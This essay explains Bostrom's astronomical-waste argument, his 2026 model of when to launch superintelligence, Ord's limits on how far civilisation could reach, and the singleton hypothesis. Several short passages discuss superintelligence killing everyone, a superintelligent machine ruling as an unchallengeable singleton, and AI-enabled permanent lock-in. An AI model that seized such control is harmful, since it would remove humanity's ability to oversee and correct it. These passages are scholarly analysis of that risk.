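# Bostrom and Ord on astronomical waste and humanity's reachable universe

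## Why failure matters more than delay: Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003)

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord are philosophers who argue that most of what humanity could ever achieve lies in the spread of Earth-originating civilisation to other stars and galaxies. Both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary research group at Oxford University that Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. It closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. Bostrom, who also trained in physics and computational neuroscience, now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Ord first worked on the ethics of global poverty and founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members donate to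 effective charities. He is now a senior researcher in AI governance at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Dr Toby Ord*.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. How bad such an outcome would be depends on whether the lives it prevents count as a loss, which ethicists dispute. Total utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, including that of people who would otherwise never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. If everyone died painlessly tonight, the loss on the person-affecting view would be the remainder of some eight billion lives, and total utilitarians would add every life that would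 have followed.

### Counting the lives

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the fact that stars are burning with nobody to use their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to sustain people with good lives, so every year without space settlement means losing good lives that could have been lived. Bostrom estimates the size of that loss.

Milan Ćirković had already estimated, from the rate at which entropy increases in our supercluster of galaxies, that at least 10^46 potential lives are lost per century. Bostrom set this figure aside because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to productive use, and no known technology comes close to that. He wanted a lower bound that relied only on machines that someone had already argued were feasible.

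For his own calculation, Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars. With advanced molecular nanotechnology, a civilisation might use a star's output to run a planet-sized computer that performs 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, or fewer, so computers powered by all those stars could simulate 10^38 human minds at once (10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17). If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has a little over 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

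Some of these inputs are much shakier than others. The figure of 10^42 comes from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury on hypothetical star-powered computers. The figure for the brain comes from Bostrom's own earlier work and from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had put it lower. The estimate also assumes that whatever matters morally about a brain, including consciousness, depends on how the brain functions and not on what it is made of. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, states this assumption more openly than Bostrom did. If the assumption is false, the 10^38 simulated people may not matter morally.

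For readers who doubt the first count, Bostrom offered a second that includes only biological humans. Assuming an average star could sustain 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would still lose over 10^13 lives, or more than ten trillion. The two counts differ by a factor of about 10^15, but Bostrom's argument only requires the number to be huge. He also left out everything beyond the supercluster, partly because another civilisation is more likely to have settled much of a wider region before ours arrived.

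### From speed to safety

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should worry more about settlement never happening than about it happening late. Delay still matters a great deal on these numbers, since bringing settlement forward by a single second would add some 10^29 lives, or 10^13 on the cautious count, and hardly any other good deed could compete with that. But a delay loses only the lives that would have filled the years of waiting, whereas an existential catastrophe also loses the lives of all the years after it.

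Bostrom estimated that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would outweigh a delay of over 10 million years. He did not derive the figure, but a short calculation supports it. Suppose the resources within reach would support value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total, while a one-percentage-point rise in the probability of settlement adds a hundredth of the total in expectation. The two are equal when d = T/100. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even if T is one billion, d is 10 million. If success is far from certain, the figure is higher, because delay loses value only if settlement would have happened. At even odds of success, one percentage point is equivalent to a delay of 20 million years.

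The number of lives per second does not affect this result, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from failure alike and so cancels out. The exchange rate would be the same with 10^13 lives per second or with ten. This is a better reason for indifference to the exact figures than the one Bostrom gave.

Anyone alive today could cause or prevent delays of only years or decades, which are negligible against a break-even point in the millions of years. Contributors to the EA Forum entry, following the researcher Paul Christiano, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so they would not expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of the attainable value per year (Ord later worked out the annual loss from the expansion of the universe). A decade of delay then wastes perhaps a billionth of the total,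 while a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much. They add that most existential risk comes from new technologies, so speeding up technology would also change the level of risk, and that effect would far outweigh the value of the time saved.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians, and that they could simplify the rule of maximising expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!" Some later writers who accept that the stakes are vast have objected to making this the only goal.

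### What the argument takes for granted

The first premise is that value adds up across people, so one person's happy life does not count for less because many others are also happy. Bostrom pointed out that this premise is weaker than utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty can accept it, as long as more of these is better. Someone who counts diversity as part of the good, and thinks each additional person adds less of it, can still reach a similar conclusion if some other significant part of the good does add up.

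Bostrom also assumed that a good does not matter less for coming later, though he thought his conclusion could survive some discounting. That may be true of the claim that the waste is enormous, but the trade-off between risk and delay is much more sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless stream of value is worth only a hundred times its yearly flow. T then shrinks from a billion years to a hundred, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies one year of delay instead of 10 million. Anyone who discounts wellbeing at the rates familiar from economics should therefore reject the argument's central figure, though utilitarians commonly reject such discounting in ethics. Bostrom conceded in a note that utilitarians might have to compromise on this if our actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he set aside.

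Bostrom called it a weak assumption that future lives would be worth living. People commonly suppose that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably also be able to provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might choose not to, and could treat some of its members very badly. The long T also depends on the premise that a civilisation which escapes today's dangers will last for billions of years. If some risk of catastrophe continued in every century, the expected future would be far shorter.

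The remaining premise, and the easiest to miss, is that humanity will settle space if it survives. Bostrom treated the probability of eventual settlement as the same as the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, but he gave no argument that survivors would go. Humanity might survive for a billion years and stay at home because most people preferred it. The paper has references for star-powered computers and nanotechnology, but nothing on spacecraft, travel times or the motives of the people who would have to leave.

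A defender could reply that the definition of existential risk covers this case, since a civilisation that never leaves its star has lost most of its potential. That makes the maxim easier to defend but less informative. "Minimize existential risk" would then partly mean "make sure that settlement happens", and how likely survivors are to settle other stars would remain an open question. A free and contented decision to stay on Earth would also count as a catastrophe, at least if it were permanent. Bostrom used engineering sketches to argue that a civilisation could use the resources of other stars, and ethical premises to argue that this would be good, but he assumed that a surviving humanity would do it.

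Bostrom's paper, subtitled "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", uses "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of delay. Many later writers use the phrase for the much larger loss if settlement fails. The EA Forum entry gives several examples, including the researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste that would follow if an asteroid made humanity extinct. The entry's contributors suggest "astronomical stakes" for this second sense. The distinction matters because Bostrom argues that preventing failure is more important than avoiding delay.

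### People who are already alive

None of this persuades someone who holds a person-affecting view, because on that view the trillions of unborn people don't count. For the most part, neither do people who will be born in the coming centuries. Bostrom explained in a note that almost any action with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. The alternatives therefore lead to different sets of people, and hardly any particular future person ends up better or worse off. In practice, the view amounts to concern for the interests of people now living.

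For person-affecting utilitarians, the priority of existential risk depends on whether anyone alive today could live to see space settlement. If the chance is negligible, extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom placed it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should then treat existential risk as very important without neglecting other problems, and should work wherever they can do the most good.

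Bostrom thought the chance was not negligible, since medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing, or machine intelligence might transform technology within a lifetime. He argued that technological forecasting has too poor a record for anyone to put the probability below, say, 1 percent. (That record also includes many breakthroughs that failed to arrive on schedule, so it doesn't support a figure much above 1 percent either.) He then asked how much a living person would gain from a share in a supercluster. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people of modest means, which suggests the gain would be very small. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value of those should taper off. If it does not, even a 1 percent chance of billions of subjective years is worth an astronomical amount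 to the person who has it.

On these assumptions, extinction becomes a far greater loss for people alive now, since it would destroy that chance as well as their remaining decades. Dying of old age would destroy the chance too, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying before the technology arrives. A total utilitarian can accept a generation dying before then, provided that humanity eventually develops the technology, and so should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

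### "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence"

Bostrom put no numbers on that trade-off for more than twenty years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does so for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Such AI might cure ageing or might kill everyone. The calculation counts the medical benefit but not space settlement.

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and Bostrom assumed this would rise to 1,400 if the launch didn't kill everyone. That is what life expectancy would be if people of all ages died at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97 percent. This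 limit is high largely because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

In a second model, people can wait while research makes the system safer. The probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year, while about 2.5 percent of people die of ordinary causes. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth annually, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of 9.4 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk drops to about 19 percent in that time, and roughly a fifth of the people alive at the beginning die before the launch. Waiting longer gains nothing, because another year would remove about two percentage points of risk, but ordinary deaths would deprive about the same share of people of the long life they might have had. With a starting risk of 20 percent the best wait is eight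 months, and with 5 percent there is no reason to wait.

Bostrom varied the model in many ways, and in one variation he returned to the question he had raised with Bill Gates. If people discount future years at 3 percent and life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best wait in the 50 percent case is 6.7 years, or 8.4 if extra years also have diminishing value. In another variation, safety research advances fastest once researchers can examine the finished system. This favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He added that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

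Bostrom deliberately left out aliens, the moral status of digital minds, infinite ethics and, above all, the impersonal perspective, which counts all possible future generations. The analysis therefore excludes the future lives that decided his 2003 argument. In a note to the online version, he explained that he had planned an impersonal analysis but dropped it for length, and that it might never get done.

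Putting them back changes the answer. If the same 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year and a billion years of value are at stake, the 2003 reasoning implies that waiting is worthwhile until another year would remove less than about a one-in-a-billion risk, which takes roughly 170 years. That assumes steady progress in safety and no other threats, which would shorten the wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger from advanced AI against the background risks that accumulate during a delay, and found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more.

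The 2026 paper develops the person-affecting part of "Astronomical Waste" and does not reverse its main conclusion. In it, Bostrom cites the older paper as showing that even very long delays can be optimal, from an impersonal perspective, if they lower existential risk. The case for speed now requires only good medicine, rather than the small chance of vast cosmic wealth it relied on in 2003.

The change of emphasis dismayed some of his admirers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who most shaped his views on AI. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice. He also objects that the model measures wellbeing and ignores most of what people want, including any concern they have for future generations. Häggström finds no mention of consent either, and thinks at least a solid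 majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

Bostrom answered a reader who had made similar complaints below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. It might be one part of a more plausible view, or one bloc in a "moral parliament", a way of giving weight to several ethical theories when unsure which is right. He answered the charge that he had put a utilitarian planner in the patient's place by saying that patients make the final decision about surgery and can still use an analysis of the odds. He agreed that people might quote the paper loosely to support acceleration.

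This fairly answers the suspicion that Bostrom has changed his mind, but it does not answer Häggström's point about preferences. A calculation on behalf of existing people could include their wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom left that wish for the impersonal analysis, which he may never write. Including it now would lower the 97 percent limit by an amount that depends on how much of their own chance at 1,400 years of life people would give up for humanity to continue.

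## How far humanity could reach: Ord's "The Edges of Our Universe" (2021)

Bostrom counted the stars in a single supercluster without considering how people would reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated the farthest that anything leaving Earth could ever travel, whatever technology people may invent. This distance is finite because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The region within it contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least a hundred million times as many as Bostrom's 10^13.

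### Why expansion sets a limit

Distant galaxies move apart because the space between them stretches, but gravity holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together. It also binds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies into the Local Group. Everything outside the Local Group will eventually recede from it.

Cosmologists measure the expansion of space with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between unbound galaxies have doubled. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which stays roughly constant as space expands. A galaxy 10 billion light years away today will be 20 billion light years away when a(t) reaches 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light years.

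Light crosses one light year of space every year, but that amounts to only 1/a(t) light years of comoving distance, so light makes less and less progress from galaxy to galaxy. Ord used the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown form of energy driving the acceleration, stays constant. In this model, distances eventually double every 12 billion years. If they already did, a light ray leaving today would cover about 8.7 billion light years of comoving distance in the first 12 billion years, half as much in the next 12 billion, half as much again in the next, and so on. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. Ord's fuller calculation, which accounts for the matter that still affects the expansion, gives a limit of 16.5 billion light years.

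Ord named the sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years the affectable universe. The observable universe, from which light has had time to reach Earth since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. A light ray that set out at the Big Bang and passes Earth today has covered 46.4 billion light years and has 16.5 billion still to go, so the farthest that light can ever travel is the sum of the two radii, 62.9 billion light years.

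Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 percent, of the volume of the observable one. Ord estimated that it contains about 20 billion of the observable universe's roughly 400 billion galaxies. Some of those 20 billion are receding faster than light, but a signal can still reach them because the space it has already crossed keeps expanding behind it. Anyone who wanted to return, or even send a message home, could go only half as far, to 8.2 billion light years.

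These figures are upper bounds. A spacecraft that averages a fraction f of the speed of light gets f times as far and so can reach f³ times as many galaxies. At half the speed of light it can reach an eighth as many, and at 10 percent a thousandth, or 20 million. Below about 0.2 percent, a ship starting from Earth's position could not escape the Milky Way. Settlers also might not be able to use everything they reached, since 98 percent of all matter is either dark matter or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies.

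A civilisation that exists now up to 33 billion light years away, twice the affectable radius, could also reach some of the galaxies that humanity could reach, and might get to them first. Humanity would then have to share those galaxies or do without them.

### Getting there

Settling the Milky Way would be much easier than leaving it. In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord pointed out that a civilisation that can cross six light years at a time could reach almost all the stars in our galaxy, because each new settlement can launch the next ships. He estimated that people travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light, and taking a thousand years to establish each settlement, could settle the whole galaxy within 100 million years. That estimate looks cautious, because a six-light-year trip would take 600 years at that speed. The frontier would therefore advance six light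 years every 1,600 years and cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in under 30 million years.

There are hardly any places to stop between groups of galaxies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked with Ord at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in "Eternity in six hours" (2013) that a civilisation with good automation could cross these gaps too. It would surround the Sun with solar collectors and use the power to launch self-replicating probes at every galaxy within reach. The launch would need six hours of the Sun's output, which gives the paper its title.

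A rough calculation supports their claim about energy. A kilogram moving at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10^16 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity now uses in 20 minutes. Sending a one-tonne probe to each of the 2.5 billion galaxies within reach at that speed would take about a minute and a half of the Sun's output, assuming perfect efficiency and no fuel for braking.

Braking takes far more energy. A rocket has to carry its braking fuel from the start, and the amount rises steeply with speed. If the exhaust leaves at 5 percent of the speed of light, an optimistic figure for nuclear fusion, stopping from half the speed of light takes about 59,000 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram that arrives. Stopping from 10 percent takes only about six, but the slower ship can reach far fewer galaxies. Even the larger figure would increase the minute and a half of sunlight only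 to about two months. Ord mentions that the expansion of space could slow the ship instead, since moving objects gradually lose speed relative to the galaxies they pass. That could cut the distance the ship can reach by as much as half, and so the number of galaxies by up to seven-eighths.

Survival in transit is the weakest part of the case. The Virgo Cluster, the nearest cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would take about 100 million years to get there. It would then have to brake, find raw materials and build a settlement. The longest-lived spacecraft so far have worked for about half a century. Going faster shortens the journey for those on board, but Ord notes that it also raises the energy of each collision with dust.

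Ord suggests that designers could make probes resistant to damage, able to repair themselves, or very numerous. Sending many probes helps only if they fail independently. If each had one chance in a thousand of arriving, at least one of 10,000 would almost certainly arrive. But a slow fault in their shared design would stop them all, and nobody can run a 100-million-year test before launch. Living things have lasted for billions of years by repairing and copying themselves, but they had a constant supply of energy, which is scarce between galaxies. These problems don't make the journey impossible, and a civilisation could spend millions of years improving its probes. But nobody has yet shown that such a machine could be built, and Ord says only that it would take very impressive engineering.

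He adds that the journey would be especially difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. The larger estimates of humanity's reach therefore depend on machines, either as settlers or as builders of a place where people could live. If no machine can survive the crossing, humanity's reach shrinks from billions of galaxies to the Local Group. That would still include the Milky Way, which alone has more than 100 billion planets. Gravity will eventually merge the whole group into one galaxy, so settlers could wait for the merger instead of crossing the gaps between its galaxies.

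### What a delay costs

A signal that leaves a year from now loses one year of travel, which at today's scale is one light year of comoving distance. The affectable radius therefore shrinks by one light year a year. For small changes, the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius, so the yearly loss is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year. His figures for longer delays are similar for any travel speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light:

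| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies still reachable at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | almost all 20 billion |
| 50 million years | 1% | 19.8 billion |
| 100 million years | 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | nearly all | the 55 in the Local Group |

Ord concluded that there is little reason to rush. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually build, by one part in 5 billion. A third of that improvement in the ships' speed would be enough, because the volume they can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

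Ord divides the future into two eras at the 150-billion-year mark. In the era of connection, which includes the present, ships and signals can still pass between groups of galaxies, so wars and bad ideas can spread between them too. In the era of isolation, each group is permanently cut off from the others, though its stars will shine for trillions of years more. Anyone who wants distant settlements to keep to a common purpose has to arrange it before contact ends. There would be time, since a traveller at light speed would reach 99 percent of the affectable galaxies within 100 billion years.

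One percent of the reachable galaxies become unreachable in 50 million years, which is five times the delay that Bostrom would accept for a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk. The two figures measure different losses. Bostrom's figure fits the case of a fixed set of stars that stay useful for a billion years, so that each year of waiting wastes a billionth of their value. Ord counts the galaxies that become unreachable, about 0.2 billionths of the total each year, but not the time during which the remaining galaxies go unused. A real delay would cause both losses, which add up to 1.2 billionths a year, or 1 percent in a little over 8 million years.

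Which loss is larger depends on how long the future lasts. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a general formula for the value of making progress arrive sooner. Let v₀ be the value that humanity produces per year now, and v_τ the value it will produce per year at the end of its history. Bringing the whole future forward by a short time δt skips a stretch of life at the present level, worth about v₀δt. If something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the death of the stars, humanity gains an extra stretch at the final level, worth v_τδt. The change in total value is then

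δV ≈ (v_τ − v₀)δt.

If the end date also moves forward by δt, nothing replaces the skipped period, and δV ≈ −v₀δt. This could happen if humanity were going to destroy itself with some future technology, because faster progress would bring that technology sooner. Suppose humanity produces one unit of value a year now and will produce a million a year at the end. A one-year advance gains 999,999 units if the end date is fixed, but loses one unit if the end also comes a year sooner. Ord allows that the advance could still be worthwhile if it skipped some of the danger in the years it removed.

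According to Ord, Bostrom had in mind an end whose date is fixed. Earlier settlement would let humanity reach its full scale sooner without changing when the stars run down. The length of the future does not appear in either version of the formula, whereas the value of reducing existential risk grows with that length.

The formula assumes that a delay leaves the rest of the future unchanged, which is not quite true for settlement. A civilisation that leaves a year late has one part in 5 billion fewer galaxies for the rest of its history. This loss grows with the length of the future, and it exceeds the loss of the year itself once the future is longer than about 5 billion years. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so Ord's 50 million years is probably the better guide for a civilisation that lasts as long as they do.

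The unused starlight that Bostrom began with may be a small loss. *The Edges of Our Universe* points out that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could exploit black holes would therefore lose little from the starlight that shone before it arrived. It might even choose to wait before using its fuel, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and space will go on cooling for about 1.4 trillion years. The same fuel could eventually power far more computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work in such cold, and Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned the strategy.

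### If dark energy changes

All these limits assume that the density of dark energy stays constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and the density is constant if w = −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable. If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms in a "Big Rip", and a civilisation has much less time. If w is above −1/3, expansion stops accelerating and travellers can reach any galaxy given enough time. Ord doubted that this last case would bring unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilisations would claim their own shares.

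When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1. The strongest challenge since then has come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey in Arizona that is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *DESI DR2 Results II*, combined its first three years of data with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Changing dark energy fitted the data better than constant dark energy by 3.1 sigma, which chance would produce about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually ask for five sigma, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries. Adding exploding stars as distance markers gave results from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026).

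Newer results mostly favour changing dark energy at near three sigma. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, included more precise measurements from distant hydrogen gas and found a preference of 2.7 sigma, or 3.2 sigma when they added data from exploding stars. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merged two catalogues into a set of 2,884 exploding stars and found 3.3 sigma, although a Bayesian comparison of the two models favoured changing dark energy only weakly.

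Much of the signal comes from combining measurements of the early and late universe. In *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the DESI and exploding-star data differed from constant dark energy by only 1.57 sigma, and adding the microwave background raised this to 3.05. An undetected error in one data set could therefore look like a change in dark energy. However, *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combined DESI's data with six years of data from the separate Dark Energy Survey and found a 2.3 sigma preference for changing dark energy without the microwave background. Misjudged error bars do not seem to explain the signal either. When *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) let the uncertainties in the DESI and exploding-star data vary, the preference fell only from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma.

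Cosmologists remain divided over DESI's result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by it, and reports that George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident the team has misinterpreted it.

Even if dark energy is changing, the data do not show how it will change in the future. Most of these analyses use the formula w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), where a is the scale factor. The best fit in *Supernovae Unite* has w₀ = −0.861 and w_a = −0.60, so expansion is still accelerating today. If the formula continued to hold, w would rise above −1/3 in a little over 10 billion years, when distances are 1.9 times what they are now. But the formula is a convenient summary of past expansion, and dark energy need not follow it later.

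The observable radius of 46.4 billion light years would hardly change, because it depends on expansion that has already happened. The affectable radius, the 62.9 billion total and the start of the era of isolation all depend on the future. If dark energy weakened but acceleration continued, the reachable region would still be finite, though probably larger, and each year of delay would put a smaller share of it out of reach. If acceleration ended for good, no galaxy would become unreachable and the era of isolation would never come. The case for patience would then be stronger than Ord made it, unless gravity later reversed the expansion. Schilling describes that as a remote possibility, and it would end in a "Big Crunch", which would limit the time any civilisation had.

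## One decision-maker or many: Bostrom's singleton hypothesis (2006)

Physics limits how far humanity's ships could travel, but people or machines would decide how many to send and how much fuel to burn. Thousands of competing groups or a single authority might make those decisions. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a short note published in a journal in 2006, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

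A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. Bostrom also included cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could have the same effect, because once enough people followed it, everyone else would gain by joining. A singleton could still contain many people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

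A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, because it could not rule out a threat from them. A singleton that let its colonies become independent would therefore stop being one.

### How likely is a singleton?

The singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question and thought it "more likely true than not". He set no date, and the hypothesis would hold under a world state, a dominant AI or universal agreement on values. This makes it easier to believe but less informative about what the future would be like.

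Over thousands of years, people have gone from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and Bostrom extrapolated this trend to a single world order. But large political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires and the Soviet Union dissolved. Bostrom also expected surveillance, lie detection, mind control and AI to make a singleton easier to create, though he thought cryptography could make centralised control harder.

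A breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might produce a singleton much faster, if its developers used their lead to stop others from catching up. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, doubts that any lead would be large enough. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware takes time to scale up, and weaker agents can form coalitions against the strongest. But coalitions only help if their members notice the danger in time, and Millidge accepts that the outcome depends partly on whether cyberattack is easier than defence.

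Bostrom also thought a catastrophe could create demand for a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. These are weak precedents, because both bodies left armies and taxes to their member states. After a disaster, rivals can agree that they need a common authority but still not trust one another to run it. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, but the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted there and refused.

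These grounds make a singleton plausible, but they don't show that it is more likely than not. A better argument starts from Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton might be permanent. If so, a divided world could become a singleton at any time and would then stay one. Even a 1 percent chance per century would make a singleton more likely than not within 7,000 years. The argument fails if people first settle places too far apart for anyone to control them all.

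### Hanson's race

Bostrom hoped a singleton would solve several problems, including a wasteful race to settle space. He took the prediction of such a race from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so it goes to whoever lands first. Settlers differ in their values, and each colony is free to act on its own.

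Suppose each generation covers a distance x in a time T, so that the frontier advances at speed x/T. By the time a colony launches, it has resources R to spend on seeds that cost C each, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the trip. The expected number of surviving successors is

G = R/(C × A).

If G is greater than 1, a colony can leave sooner, which reduces R, or aim farther, which increases A, and still replace itself. Colonies that do so pull ahead and claim the best stars, while those that use their resources for anything else fall behind. This continues until G falls to 1 and colonies have no surplus growth left to trade for speed. A frontier colony able to build a million seeds would then launch them all, and on average one would survive.

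Durability is very valuable in such a race. If the danger per light year is constant, a seed with a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving a trip would have a one-in-a-million chance if it were twice as tough. Hanson therefore valued a million of the tougher seeds as highly as a trillion plain ones.

Bostrom wrote that the race would "burn up our cosmic commons", but Hanson expected much to be left. He compared the frontier to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. For instance, capturing most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. Settlers who fell behind would share their ancestors' values and hurry after the frontier, so the leftovers would go unused. But slower settlers with other values might come later and use them. Hanson called this possibility perhaps the most serious omission from his model. If it happened, the race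 might waste only a small part of what humanity could reach.

Hanson's model also needs many generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, notes that it differs from Hanson's model here because long-range settlement involves few generations, so competition might favour other strategies. A frontier crossing the Milky Way in six-light-year hops would go through about 17,000 generations, whereas a probe sent from the Sun straight to another galaxy needs only one. Rival groups could still race to launch first. According to *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, it is unclear how much they would waste because nobody knows how quickly a civilisation could turn most of a star's energy into faster or more numerous probes.

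A singleton could prevent the race by deciding who leaves, when, and at what speed. Hanson (2008) likewise made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom called the race incompatible with the singleton hypothesis because it would be globally wasteful. But he added that the hypothesis does not specify what goal a singleton would have. A singleton whose only goal was to spread as fast as possible would deliberately use up the same resources.

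### A singleton that stays at home

Bostrom also warned about the dangers of a singleton. When one state among many stagnates or turns tyrannical, competitors may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, people may leave, and reformers can look to better-run societies. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and it might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. A good singleton could reduce this risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

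In a later draft manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggested that AI censorship and lie detection may make a permanent, worldwide lock-in feasible for the first time. He also worried that institutions able to police AI globally might extend their own mandates and prevent superintelligence from ever being built. A catastrophe could create demand for such institutions.

A singleton could well refuse to settle space, a possibility Bostrom's 2005 note does not discuss. Hanson makes the case in his blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. Within a few centuries, he expects a strong world government to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in human values. Independent colonies could undo all of that, even if only one group escaped and kept expanding. The government might therefore ban interstellar settlement beyond some manageable distance.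 The ban would leave humanity at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding alien civilisation, but Hanson expects such a meeting to be perhaps a billion years away, too distant to outweigh more immediate concerns.

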